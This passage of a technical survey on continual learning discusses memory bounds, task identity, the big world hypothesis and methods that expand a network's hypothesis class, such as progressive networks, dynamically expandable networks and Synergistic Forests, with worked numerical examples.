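If a fixed class contains no hypothesis that suits all the tasks, no training method will produce one. The learner can also fail even when a suitable hypothesis exists, because finding it may require remembering more about earlier tasks than the learner can store.

### Tasks that contradict each other

Suppose the input (1, 1) must give 2 in task A and 0 in task B. The two-weight model returns w₁ + w₂ for this input in both tasks. If that sum is s, the squared errors are (s − 2)² and s², and their total is smallest at s = 1, where each error is 1. A larger network with the same two inputs would do no better, because any function gives only one output for a given input and these inputs don't identify the task.

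A third input, x₃, can identify the task. Let x₃ be 0 in task A and 1 in task B. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the weights (1, 1, −2) give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 in task A and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 in task B. Adding x₃ expands the hypothesis class, because the learner can now produce functions that depend on the task. Contradictory tasks require a class that can use task identity, but a designer who expected them could have included x₃ from the start, so the class need not grow during learning.

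The extra input does not prevent forgetting. Suppose the learner has weights (1, 1, 0) after task A and then trains only on task B, whose input is now (1, 1, 1). Gradient descent lowers all three weights equally until the output is 0, at (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). The output on task A falls from 2 to 2/3, a squared error of 1.78. Replaying A's example or freezing the first two weights would have led to (1, 1, −2), which fits both tasks.

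### Time as an input

When tasks alternate on a regular schedule, the learner can use the time in place of x₃. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) considers two tasks that alternate in this way. A straight line solves either task, but no unchanging hypothesis does well on both. The paper proposes keeping one hypothesis for each task and switching between them on schedule. It calls this prospective learning because the learner predicts which task is coming, whereas most methods adapt only after the task has changed.

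In one of the group's experiments, two clusters of points swapped labels every 500 steps. A learner that updated its weights after each example made many errors after every swap, then recovered by unlearning the previous task. Another learner, which always chose the hypothesis with the lowest error on all past data, learned the first task but failed completely on the second.

A later paper also called *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. The input never changes, and the label is 1 with probability 20% at odd times and 80% at even times. A hypothesis that always makes the same guess is wrong half the time. One that guesses 0 at odd times and 1 at even times is wrong only 20% of the time, the lowest possible rate.

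They also trained networks that received the time, encoded as sine and cosine waves of different periods, along with the usual input. In one problem, the correct label for a number alternated every 20 steps between its sign and the opposite sign. The error of the network with the time input fell to zero. Three methods without it did much worse, including one designed for continual learning without task identity. No hypothesis available to those three methods could have solved both tasks, so their higher error does not show that they learn badly.

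The main theorem of De Silva and colleagues gives conditions under which a learner that takes time into account approaches the lowest achievable risk. It uses a sequence of hypothesis classes, each containing the one before, but De Silva and colleagues explain that they could have used a single fixed class. They let the class grow to save data, because a learner with little data does better with a small class, as Bottou and Bousquet's bound on estimation error suggests.

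A fixed hypothesis class can cover even an infinite number of different tasks. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) tested a problem in which two clusters of inputs, and the boundary between them, drifted steadily, so that every step was a new task. A network given powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on) learned to predict the drift. A network given sine and cosine waves did worse on this problem but better on one with periodic switches. All the tasks in the drifting problem depend on two numbers, the boundary's starting position and its speed. A fixed class is enough if it contains the rule for how the tasks change, so the designer has to know roughly what kind of rule to expect.

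Knowing the time is much less useful when tasks change at random. In another example from De Silva and colleagues, the label changes at each step with 90% probability. Someone who knows the current label can predict the next one with 90% accuracy, but the label ten steps ahead with only about 55%. No learner can predict labels in the distant future better than chance. When tasks change at random, a learner needs some other cue or has to work out the task from the input.

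### Counting what a memory can hold

Knowing which task it faces helps a learner only if it remembers what that task requires. Suppose there are ten unrelated tasks, and each has one correct answer out of 16 possibilities. There are 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of answers, so the learner needs 40 bits to remember which one it has seen. A 32-bit memory has only 2³² states, so it can represent at most one in 256 of the sequences, however the learner encodes them.

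The limit applies to everything the learner keeps, including its weights, stored examples and notes. A learner that keeps m bits in total can reach at most 2ᵐ different hypotheses. A memory of 40 bits is enough for these ten tasks, but an eleventh would raise the requirement to 44. If unrelated tasks keep arriving and the learner must remember every answer, any fixed memory will eventually be too small.

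That point may be a long way off. At 32 bits each, the weights and constants of the small digit network described earlier take up about 15.3 million bits, enough in principle for 3.8 million tasks of this kind. The practical limit is lower, because gradient descent can't set every bit independently and small changes to a weight often don't change the output.

The calculation also depends on several conditions. If each answer is the previous one plus a constant, wrapping around after 16, the learner needs only the first answer and the constant, which take 8 bits for any number of tasks. If only the latest eight tasks matter, 32 bits are enough for a sequence of any length. If occasional errors are acceptable, the learner can remember eight of the ten answers and guess the other two, for an expected accuracy of about 81%.

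### The memory needed in the worst case

The tasks in the counting example are unrelated. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that a learner does not always need much less memory when a single simple hypothesis solves all its tasks.

In their setting, a learner meets k tasks in turn. During each one it can draw as many examples as it likes, but when the task ends it keeps only what fits in its memory. At the end it must produce a function whose error is at most ε on every task, and it must succeed with a probability of at least 99%. Some hypothesis in a known class has zero error on all the tasks. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, up to a constant, and b the number of bits needed to describe one input. For any values of k and d, any ε up to 1%, and any sufficiently large b, there is a class for which the learner needs at least a constant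 times

k × d × b / ε

bits of memory. This holds even if the final function can lie outside the class. Writing down the correct hypothesis takes only about d × b bits. With 1,000 tasks and an allowed error of 0.1%, the learner may need on the order of a million times more memory to find that hypothesis than to store it.

A small version of the construction, with ten blocks of 16 numbers, shows why. In each of the first ten tasks, the learner sees one number from a different block, labeled 1. In the eleventh task, it sees eight other numbers from a single block, all labeled 0. Each hypothesis in the class labels every number in nine of the blocks 1. In the remaining block, it labels one number 1 and the other 15 numbers 0.

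There are only 10 × 16 = 160 such hypotheses, so 8 bits are enough to identify the right one. But the learner has no information about which block will matter until the eleventh task arrives, so to be sure of having the right number, it must store all ten, which takes 40 bits.

The learner could forget the first ten tasks, memorise the numbers that the eleventh task labels 0, and label everything else 1. This takes at most 20 bits: 4 to name the block and 1 for each number in it. Chen and colleagues rule this out by making the blocks so large that the list of zeros takes as much memory as the numbers it would replace. The learner could also keep only a rough hint about each number, such as which of 100 groups it belongs to, and still be right most of the time. To rule that out, they replace the single numbers with lines on a grid of points, for which a short hint is not enough. The factor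 of 1/ε appears because the full construction uses about k/ε blocks.

The formal proof divides the problem among three people. Alice sees all the tasks but the last and sends a message to Bob. Bob sees the last task and sends a message to Charlie, who has to label a new point. The two messages stand for the learner's memory before and after the last task, so if Charlie cannot succeed with short messages, no learner can succeed with a small memory. The argument would fail without Charlie, because Alice could send Bob any hypothesis that fits her tasks and Bob could correct it with his own data. The resulting function would be right on every task, but describing it might take a lot of memory.

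Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the bound matches the memory needed to store about d/ε training examples for each task. In the worst case, then, no method can use much less memory than full replay. If every task supplies the same number of examples, a learner for one of these difficult classes needs storage proportional to all the data it has seen, so it cannot retain every task within the storage limit that Geisa and colleagues set for continual learners.

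Chen and colleagues take their bound to suggest that a learner essentially needs a new device for each task, but they prove less than that. The bound counts memory of every kind, so a network of constant size with a growing store of examples could satisfy it. The hypothesis class does not have to grow either, because the original class already contains the correct hypothesis. The theorem shows that some classes require this much memory, but it does not determine how much a particular network needs for a particular set of tasks.

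### What repeated passes can save

The requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence of tasks several times. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that resembles boosting, a method of combining weak hypotheses into a strong one. It trains a series of hypotheses, focusing each one on points that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by majority vote. A vote among several straight lines can have a bent boundary, so the final function may lie outside the class even though every hypothesis belongs to it.

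With c passes, this method needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b bits. Chen and colleagues also prove that a learner whose final function must belong to the class can need roughly k × d × b / (c³ε) bits. The table compares these two requirements for 1,000 tasks and an error of 0.1%, in multiples of d × b. It omits constants and some smaller factors, so it shows how the requirements change, not the actual number of bits.

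| Passes | Enough if the final function can lie outside the class | Needed in the worst case if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 6 | 100 | 4,600 |
| 12 | 10 | 580 |

With a single pass, the memory requirement is about 1,000,000 in both cases, so leaving the class saves no memory in the worst case. With repeated passes, a larger class can save a lot of memory even though the smaller class already contains a perfect hypothesis. But the learner can fix this larger class in advance by deciding how many hypotheses will vote.

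A learner that meets each task only once cannot make repeated passes over its tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that old tasks may routinely return for robots and self-driving cars, which often revisit similar surroundings.

### When one hypothesis solves every task

Before this work on memory in bits, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* what a learner must remember in order to forget nothing. For each task, they consider the set of weights that perform well enough on it. A learner that forgets nothing must choose weights that lie in all the sets so far. In the original two-weight example, task A allowed any point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 and task B any point with w₁ = 0, so the only shared solution was (0, 2).

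A learner that remembers only its current weights, (1, 1), after task A has no record that (0, 2) is also a solution. Since a later task might require any point on the line, the learner has to remember the whole line. Knoblauch and colleagues call the general requirement perfect memory. The learner must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every kind of solution that past tasks have not ruled out. Two solutions are of the same kind if no possible task distinguishes them. They prove that perfect memory is necessary under fairly mild conditions on the possible tasks.

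A learner can have perfect memory in this sense without storing all the data. If a thousand examples all lead to the same line, the equation of the line is enough. Knoblauch and colleagues use the result to explain why replay has usually worked better than penalties on weight changes. Stored examples let the learner approximate the remaining set of solutions, whereas a penalty assumes the set has a particular shape. That assumption is why the diagonal penalty failed in the two-weight model.

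The second half of their title is less well supported. They argue that finding weights that suit all the tasks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known algorithm that is always fast. As an example, they describe a linear model that must predict every training example to within a fixed tolerance. But each training example restricts the weights by only two linear inequalities, so a learner that has kept the inequalities can use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them all, or establish that there are none, in a reasonable time.

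For neural networks, the sets of good weights have far more complicated shapes, and computational hardness is more plausible. But finding the best weights for a single data set is already NP-hard in general, so the difficulty is not specific to learning in sequence. Because it concerns computing time, it is not by itself a reason to enlarge the hypothesis class.

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, assume that at least one setting of the weights is optimal for every task. Their ideal learner keeps the set of all settings that are optimal for the tasks so far. When a new task arrives, it keeps only the members of that set with the lowest loss on the new task. In the two-weight model, the set is first the whole plane, then the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and finally the point (0, 2). If the tasks share a solution, as assumed, the ideal learner never forgets, and it ends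 with the same solutions as joint training on all the tasks.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that computing this set is unrealistic for most models, but it is practical for linear regression. There the learner needs to store one solution and a list of the directions in which that solution can move without affecting any old task. The list never gets longer, so memory stays bounded however many tasks arrive.

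This does not contradict the bound of Chen and colleagues. The set of solutions for a linear model stays flat as tasks reduce it from a plane to a line to a point, and flat sets are easy to describe. In the ten-block example, all 160 hypotheses are possible at the start, and only ten remain after ten tasks, one for each block. The set is much smaller but harder to describe, because the learner must record which number each block contributes. Even when tasks share a solution, whether memory must grow depends on how compactly the learner can describe the remaining solutions.

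When the assumption fails, the ideal learner can do badly. In the contradictory example, task A allows the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 and task B allows the parallel line w₁ + w₂ = 0. The ideal learner keeps the whole first line because every point on it has the same squared error of 4 on task B, so it learns nothing from that task. Its total error is 4, compared with 2 for the compromise. Adding x₃ to the model turns the two lines into planes that intersect, which makes the assumption true. Whether a shared solution exists therefore depends partly on the hypothesis class, and a designer can sometimes create one by choosing a richer class.

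Peng and colleagues also describe a learner that seems to need new parameters. It compresses data by storing the directions in which they vary, and for each new task it adds only the independent directions it hasn't already covered. They summarise this rule as "New Knowledge = New Parameters". If data with 100 coordinates have so far varied in 30 independent directions, the learner stores 30. But it could equally store the 70 directions in which the data have not yet varied, and that list would get shorter with each new direction in the data. Both lists contain the same information, so in this case the growing number of parameters reflects only how the learner stores it.

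For replay with a limited store, they prove an upper bound on the extra error from keeping only some of the old examples. Each old task adds a term to the bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√s, where s is the number of examples stored for that task. If a fixed store has to cover ten times as many tasks, each gets a tenth of the examples, and the average term about triples. So a fixed store gives weaker guarantees as tasks accumulate, even when one hypothesis would solve them all, though the actual error may be far below the bound.

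### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the learner, according to the research institute Amii's summary of a talk by Javed (*AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, 2023). Such a learner could not represent the best behaviour even with unlimited data. Because of this limit, Javed recommends methods that need little computation and never stop learning.

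*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of their own environment, gives one reason to expect this. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. An agent cannot contain an exact copy of itself along with everything else, so its hypothesis space does not include the real world. The same applies to a learner that grows, because it is always smaller than the world. The argument doesn't rule out a perfect hypothesis for a narrow task such as recognising digits, which requires modelling only a tiny part of the world.

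If the learner can't store everything, it may do better to ignore some of what it sees. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung studied how best to learn with limited memory and found that ignoring information is never optimal when the world has far fewer possible states than the memory can handle, but can be optimal when it has more.

The contradictory tasks show how forgetting can help. Suppose tasks A and B alternate in blocks of 20 examples, and the learner has only the original two weights. It could settle on the compromise and always return 1, or it could adjust its weights after each example until it gets that example right. The second strategy makes a squared error of 4 on the first example of each block and no error on the other 19.

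| Learner | Average squared error during learning | Squared error on the other task at the end of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best compromise | 1 | 1 |
| Adapts to the current task | 0.2 | 4 |
| Uses x₃, with weights (1, 1, −2) | 0 | 0 |

The adapting learner completely forgets the other task in every block, yet its average error is a fifth of the compromise's. It would lose this advantage if the blocks were shorter than four examples. The learner with x₃ does better than both, but it needs to know which task it is on. The adapting learner would score better than the compromise on a test of current performance, but worse on a test of both tasks at the end of a block.

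*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes the first kind of test, in which a learner with limited capacity tries to minimize its average error over an unlimited future. Remembering an old task is then worthwhile only if it helps with later data, for example because the task returns. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and argues that environments of interest should not allow a fixed optimal policy, since an agent that found one could stop learning. This requirement makes continued adaptation necessary by excluding environments where the agent could eventually do without it.

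*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a finite part of an unlimited environment. The usual way to model a big world is to limit the learner's memory or computation, but the paper objects that such limits can be arbitrary and hide the benefits of larger models. One example it uses is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change according to the colours of their neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could in principle implement a learning agent, and the grid around it would be larger whatever the size of the patch.

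They then define a goal, interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. In their experiments, they estimate interactivity by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stopped learning would score zero on this measure, so the conclusion that agents must keep learning follows partly from the choice of goal. That conclusion may not apply to an agent whose job is to perform a fixed set of tasks reliably.

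The experiments also give some support for using larger models. Deep linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers, sustained more interactivity as their capacity increased. Deep non-linear networks had difficulty sustaining it. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore do not present continual adaptation as a substitute for capacity. A larger learner can keep more, although it still has to choose what to keep.

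### Assumptions behind the case for expansion

The strictest case for expansion assumes that the tasks are unrelated, that they never stop arriving, and that the learner must remember how to do all of them. Under these assumptions, the required memory grows without limit.

The assumption that tasks are unrelated is the least realistic. Objects, words and physical laws recur across tasks, and earlier learning often helps with later tasks, which would be impossible if they had nothing in common. But the ten-block example shows that even when tasks share a solution, the learner may not save much memory. It needs to form a compact summary of what it has learned before it knows what later tasks will require. Such a summary exists for the drifting boundary and for the tasks of a linear model, but not for the ten blocks. It is hard to tell in advance which of these examples a real sequence of tasks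 resembles, and none of the theorems gives a way to measure this for a neural network.

If the sequence of tasks has a known end, the designer can give the learner enough capacity at the start. Expansion is then optional, although it may still save computation or data early on. If nobody knows how many tasks will come, a fixed learner must either carry spare capacity that it may never use or risk running out. This is the strongest practical reason to expand, but it does not show that a large enough fixed class would fail on the tasks that arrive.

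The requirement to keep every task matters most, because without it the learner doesn't need unlimited memory, even if the tasks are unrelated and never end. Whether to impose this requirement depends on what the system is for. A program that recommends news can forget last year's fashions if they no longer help it predict what people will read. A diagnostic system should still recognize a rare disease after a year without cases, but if the disease is rare enough, forgetting it might be acceptable under a measure based only on average error.

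Even an expanding learner cannot satisfy all three assumptions indefinitely on real hardware. If each new task needs 4 bits, doubling the memory doubles the number of tasks the learner can keep. Once it fills the largest memory available, it must choose what to forget, just as a fixed learner must.

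## How a learner adds to its hypothesis class

A method for growing a learner must specify when to add a part, what to add, and how to connect it to the existing parts. Of these choices, the connections matter most for old tasks, because they determine whether those tasks can benefit from the new part. Some learners only appear to grow, and some grow without an explicit step that decides when to do so.

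### Growth, spare capacity and stored examples

In explicit expansion, an algorithm adds units, layers or whole networks during learning. PackNet resembles this but keeps the network's size fixed. It trains the network on the first task, sets the smallest weights to zero, briefly retrains the others to recover the lost accuracy, and freezes them. It then trains the zeroed weights on the second task, which can use the frozen weights without changing them. It also records which weights each task uses.

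*Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* (Vogelstein, Dey and colleagues, 2025) lists PackNet with methods that add modules, because each task gets its own part of the network. PackNet is still a fixed-class learner, since freezing weights only removes options that were there at the start. The spare capacity also runs out quickly. If each task leaves half of the available weights free, the tenth task can train only 1 in 512, or about 930 of the 478,410 parameters in the small digit network described earlier. If each task leaves three quarters free, the tenth can train about 36,000, but the first task gets only a quarter of the network.

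A nearest-neighbour learner stores every labelled example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Each stored example can add a bend to the boundary between labels, so the hypothesis class grows as data arrive, without a separate rule for expanding it. In the four-corners example, one correctly labelled point per cluster is enough to label all four clusters correctly, which no straight line can do.

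This growth depends on the amount of data, not on how much capacity the learner needs. The thousandth point from a cluster takes as much memory as the first but barely changes the predictions. A nearest-neighbour prediction also copies any error in the stored label. If 2% of labels are wrong, the prediction disagrees with a new point's label whenever exactly one of the stored label and the new label is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the time. More data will not lower this rate, but a vote among several neighbours would.

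Decision forests combine the two kinds of growth. In the forest version of Vogelstein and colleagues' method, each task adds new trees, and the trees branch more when the task has more data or a more complicated decision boundary. Most neural network methods set the size of the addition before using the data, so an easy task may get as many new weights as a hard one.

### Enlarging a network without changing its function

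A network can expand without disturbing what it already does. *Net2Net* (2015) describes two ways to enlarge a trained network so that it computes exactly the same function as before. The first widens a layer by copying randomly chosen units. As *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) sets out the rule, each copy keeps the incoming weights of the original, and all the copies of a unit share its outgoing weights equally:

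new outgoing weight = old outgoing weight / number of copies.

Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x) and has an outgoing weight of 3. Copying the unit and splitting its outgoing weight equally gives two units that each compute max(0, 2x) with an outgoing weight of 1.5. Their sum is still 3 × max(0, 2x), but the hypothesis class has grown. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), while a single unit cannot, because its output is flat on one side.

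The second way inserts a new layer that passes on its input unchanged. This works with ReLU because max(0, z) is never negative, so applying ReLU again has no effect. It fails with the logistic sigmoid, an older non-linear function that maps every number to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, and a second sigmoid would turn 0.5 into about 0.62.

Expansion by itself therefore causes no forgetting. The enlarged network starts from the old hypothesis, and any forgetting comes from the training that follows. *Net2Net* does nothing to prevent this, since all the old weights can still change. It was mainly intended to speed up the training of larger networks, and according to *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), it mentions lifelong learning as an application.

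Joudaki and colleagues found that ordinary training keeps identical units identical, so the network in the example above would never learn the absolute value if its new units were exact copies. The learner has to make the copies slightly different, which slightly changes the function.

Another option is to give a new unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as continual backpropagation does when it resets a unit. The gradient of an outgoing weight is the error at the output times the unit's activation, so the outgoing weights can change on the first step. The incoming weights start to change on the second step, once the outgoing weights are no longer zero. If both sets of weights started at zero, their gradients would also be zero and neither set would change.

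### A column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, prevent forgetting by freezing everything the network has learned. They train one network, or column, on the first task and freeze it. For the second task they add a new column, which receives the features of the first as extra inputs. In column k, layer i computes

h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) · h(k, i−1) + Σ U(k, j, i) · h(j, i−1) ), summed over all earlier columns j,

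where f is the non-linear function. The matrix W contains the ordinary weights within the column, and each matrix U contains the links from one earlier column. Training on task k changes only the W and U matrices of column k. Since no links lead from new columns to old ones, the old outputs cannot change, and Rusu and colleagues call the networks "immune to forgetting". They trained them by reinforcement learning on Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. New columns reused old features both in the low layers that process images and in the high layers that control actions.

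The links make this design grow quickly as tasks are added, because every pair of columns has its own set. T tasks need T(T − 1)/2 sets, which is 45 for ten tasks and 4,950 for a hundred. The table shows how many adjustable numbers the small digit network has when each task has two possible labels. Each column has 475,202, and full links between two columns add 160,800.

| Learner | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
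|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network with an output layer per task | 475,202 | 482,420 | 554,600 |
| A separate network for each task | 475,202 | 4.8 million | 48 million |
| Progressive network | 475,202 | 12 million | 843 million |

From the seventh task on, the links outnumber the weights in the columns. Narrower links would lower the totals but not change the rate of growth. Vogelstein and colleagues describe an alternative, DF-CNN, in which each column connects to a shared knowledge base instead of to every other column, so the total grows in proportion to T.

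Progressive networks add a column for every task, even one that is identical to an earlier task. They also need a task label to select the right column's output. Freezing a column makes its mistakes permanent. If the first task had only 50 examples and the second has 5,000 of a similar kind, the new data cannot improve the first column. The learner has only a single function available for the first task, even though its hypothesis class has grown for new ones.

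### Growing when the loss stays high

*Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks* (2017) presents a three-step method for growing a network when the old training data are no longer available. Growth depends on how well the existing network can learn the new task.

1. Selective retraining. The learner first trains a new output on the top layer of existing features, with a penalty that sets most of the connections to zero. It then traces the remaining connections down through the network and retrains only the units they lead to.
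2. Expansion. If the loss is still above a set threshold, the learner adds a fixed number of units to each layer and trains them. It then removes the ones that turn out to be unnecessary.
3. Splitting. The learner measures how far each old unit's incoming weights have moved. If a unit has moved too far, the learner restores the old version and keeps the changed one as a separate unit. It then trains the network again.

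The second step removes units by using a penalty proportional to the length of each new unit's weight vector. This penalty pushes the weights toward zero with the same strength however small they get, so it can bring all of a unit's weights to exactly zero together. The more common penalty on squared length gets weaker as the weights approach zero, so it rarely removes a unit completely.

Suppose a learner splits a unit when its weights move more than 0.5. If the weights go from (3, 4) to (3, 4.1), they have moved 0.1, so the learner does not split the unit. If they go from (3, 4) to (0, 4), they have moved 3, so the learner splits it into two units, one with the old weights and one with the new. But distance is only a rough guide to damage, because the direction of the change also matters, as in the two-weight model.

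*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* calls expansion on demand, in which a learner adds units when its loss exceeds a threshold, a significant improvement over progressive networks. But the loss can also be high when the hypothesis class is large enough, because training stopped too early, the labels are noisy, or the network has lost plasticity. In the last case, resetting inactive units might be enough. If 2% of labels are wrong and the threshold corresponds to 1% error, every task will trigger an expansion, and the new units can get below the threshold only by memorising wrong labels.

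### Letting old tasks use new parts

*Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* is the journal version of the paper that introduced Synergistic Forests. Its learner has an encoder that turns an input into features, a channel that turns the features into a score for each label, and a decoder that picks the label with the highest score. In the neural-network version, the encoder is a deep network without its output layer, and the channels are small decision forests. When a new task arrives, the learner does the following:

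1. It trains a new encoder on about two thirds of the task's examples, independently of the old encoders.
2. It builds a channel for the task. For this it passes the remaining third of the examples through the new encoder, and all of the task's examples through every old encoder. The new encoder gets only held-out examples here because its features would look too reliable on the examples that shaped them.
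3. It passes examples of each old task through the new encoder and uses the results to update that task's channel.

To classify an input, the learner passes it through all the encoders and averages the scores in the channel for the current task, so it needs the task identity.

The second step provides forward transfer and the third provides backward transfer. The old encoders never change, but performance on an old task improves because its channel can now use features learned on a later task. So freezing alone does not explain why performance on old tasks cannot improve in a progressive network. The old outputs also have no connection to the new columns, and the learner would need old data to train such a connection.

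The third step needs labelled examples of every old task, which the learner must store or generate. When Vogelstein and colleagues reduced the share of old data from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%, forward transfer stayed the same but backward transfer fell. DER, another expanding method, also relies on old data for backward transfer. It enlarges the model, then retrains it on the new data and some of the old.

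Vogelstein and colleagues say that the storage their neural-network version needs for encoders and stored examples is proportional to T + n. Their pseudocode also gives every channel a part for every encoder, so there are 100 parts after ten tasks and 10,000 after a hundred. These parts are small, and in an experiment with ten image tasks the channels took up negligible memory compared with the encoders. But the number of parts grows with the square of the number of tasks, as the number of links does in a progressive network.

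The learner can also stop adding encoders when it reaches a budget. Later tasks then get only a channel, built on the existing encoders, and the learner no longer needs to store old data. In a test with 110 tasks and a budget of 20 encoders, backward transfer fell to zero after the first 20 tasks. In another test, with 50 food-recognition tasks, adding encoders beyond about 30 brought little benefit, so without a budget the learner would have added about 20 that contributed little. The paper lists storage and training time as constant when there is a budget, but this cannot be exact, because each new task still adds a channel and examples to process.

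### Adding a feature only when the old ones fail

In *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021) prove a bound on how many features a learner adds under a simple rule. They assume that m tasks share k unknown features, where k is much smaller than both m and the input dimension d. For each new task, the learner looks for a combination of its stored features with an error below ε. If it finds one, it stores only the coefficients. If not, it learns the task from the raw inputs and adds the result as a new feature.

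In the linear version, each task labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum, so a vector of d weights describes the task. If inputs are equally likely in every direction, two tasks whose vectors are θ degrees apart disagree on a share θ/180 of the inputs. With an error threshold of 5%, the learner adds nothing for a task whose vector is within 9 degrees of one its features can produce. Suppose it has stored one feature. For a second task 5 degrees from that feature, the error would be 2.8%, so the learner adds nothing and the error remains. For a task 90 degrees away, the error would be 50%, so the learner stores that task's vector as a second feature. It can then solve any later task in the plane of these two vectors by choosing two coefficients.

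The learner must learn each new feature more accurately than the task itself requires, by a factor proportional to √k, because later tasks combine several features and their inaccuracies add up. Cao and colleagues prove that it then adds features at most on the order of

k × log(log k / ε)

times, however many tasks arrive. For k = 5 and ε = 5%, this expression is about 17. The proof considers the vectors that the stored features already approximate well. Each failure means that the new task lies well outside this region, and adding it enlarges the biggest ellipsoid that fits inside by at least 30%. Since the whole region has a limited volume, the failures must come to an end.

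The learner uses on the order of (d × k^1.5 + k × m)/ε examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 tasks, five features and a 5% error, this comes to about 320,000, compared with 20 million for learning every task separately. These figures omit constants, so they give only the rough scale of the reduction. Cao and colleagues prove that no lifelong learner can do substantially better if it treats the method for learning a single task as a black box.

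After each addition, the learner removes redundant features by looking for the smallest set of directions that stays close to all the features so far. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but in the linear case an efficient approximation needs at most 2k − 1 directions for k features, or nine for five features, and uses no old data. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 tasks, the learner then stores 9,000 numbers for the directions and 9,000 for the coefficients, compared with a million for separate weight vectors.

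The guarantee is less secure outside the linear case. Cao and colleagues extend it to networks with a hidden layer, where the bound on the number of features grows by another factor of k. But *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* points out that the proof assumes a close relation between the angle separating two tasks and how often they disagree, which may not hold for such networks. The version that Cao and colleagues tested on deep networks also omits the central rule of checking whether the existing encoders are enough before adding another. It trains a separate encoder for every task, so the bound on growth does not apply.

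### Votes among earlier predictors

*Lifelong Learning with Weighted Majority Votes* (Pentina and Urner, 2016) uses a similar rule with weaker assumptions about the data. The learner keeps a set of predictors it learned on earlier tasks, all from a basic class such as linear predictors. For each new task, it first tries a weighted vote among them. If no weighted vote is accurate enough, it learns a new predictor from the basic class and adds it to the set. When the basic class is linear, each stored predictor acts as a hidden unit, so the learner builds a neural network one unit at a time.

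As in boosting, a majority vote can produce a colouring that none of its members can produce alone. Suppose one line labels the bottom left corner blue and the other three corners red, and a second line labels only the top right corner blue. A third line lies off the edge of the sheet and labels all four corners blue. Each red corner then gets two votes for red and each blue corner gets two votes for blue, so the vote colours all four correctly.

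Voting also limits the effect of errors in the stored predictors. If a stored predictor is wrong on 1% of inputs, it can change the result of a vote on at most that 1%, whatever its weight, so k such predictors can change the result on at most k% of inputs. Pentina and Urner require each stored predictor to have an error of at most ε/(8k), so k of them together add at most ε/8 to the error of the vote.

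The number of additions depends on how varied the tasks are. Let k be the length of the longest subsequence of tasks in which votes among the earlier ones never come close to solving the next. The learner then adds at most k predictors, provided that the inputs of different tasks have similar distributions. For n tasks and a basic class of VC dimension V, the number of examples is on the order of

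(n × k + V × k²)/ε,

compared with n × V/ε for learning each task separately. If n and V are both 1,000 and k is 5, the bound is about 33 times smaller. But the saving disappears as k grows, and once k reaches 32 the bound is higher than for separate learning. Pentina and Urner also give a version for a learner that does not know n or k in advance, with k³ in place of k². In the same example, that bound stops showing a saving when k reaches 10.

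With both of these rules, the learner needs fewer examples because it first searches a smaller class built from its growing set of features or predictors. Neither rule lets it escape a hypothesis class that is too small. When the stored parts fail, the learner falls back on a fixed class, which is linear rules on the raw inputs in Cao and colleagues' linear version and the basic class in Pentina and Urner's work. Both proofs assume that this fixed class contains a solution. If a task with the colours of the four corners arrived before the learner had suitable lines to vote with, it would fall back on a single line and still get a corner wrong.

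### Refitting instead of growing

A learner can also respond to a failed test by revising its existing representation. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* describes a learner that keeps one shared representation and trains a small prediction layer on a few examples of each new task. If the result is good enough, the learner moves on to the next task. Otherwise, it collects more examples and refits the representation, within the same fixed class, to the new task together with the earlier tasks that failed the test.

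This procedure makes lifelong learning a series of multi-task problems, and the bound depends on how many of them the learner has to solve. The paper introduces a quantity for this, the task-eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which each task reveals something new, in the sense that some wrong representation would have suited all the earlier tasks but does not suit this one. For linear regression with k shared features it is at most on the order of k × log(1/ε). The total number of examples for T tasks is then on the order of

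(k × T + d × k³)/ε².

The first term covers training and testing a prediction layer for each task, which the learner would have to do even if it knew the right representation from the start. The second covers finding the representation and doesn't depend on T. With 1,000 inputs and five features, the second term makes up 96% of the total for 1,000 tasks but only about 2% for a million. The memory needed for old examples also stays bounded. In simulations with 50 tasks and little noise, the learner fitted its representation about three times with three features and eight times with eight.

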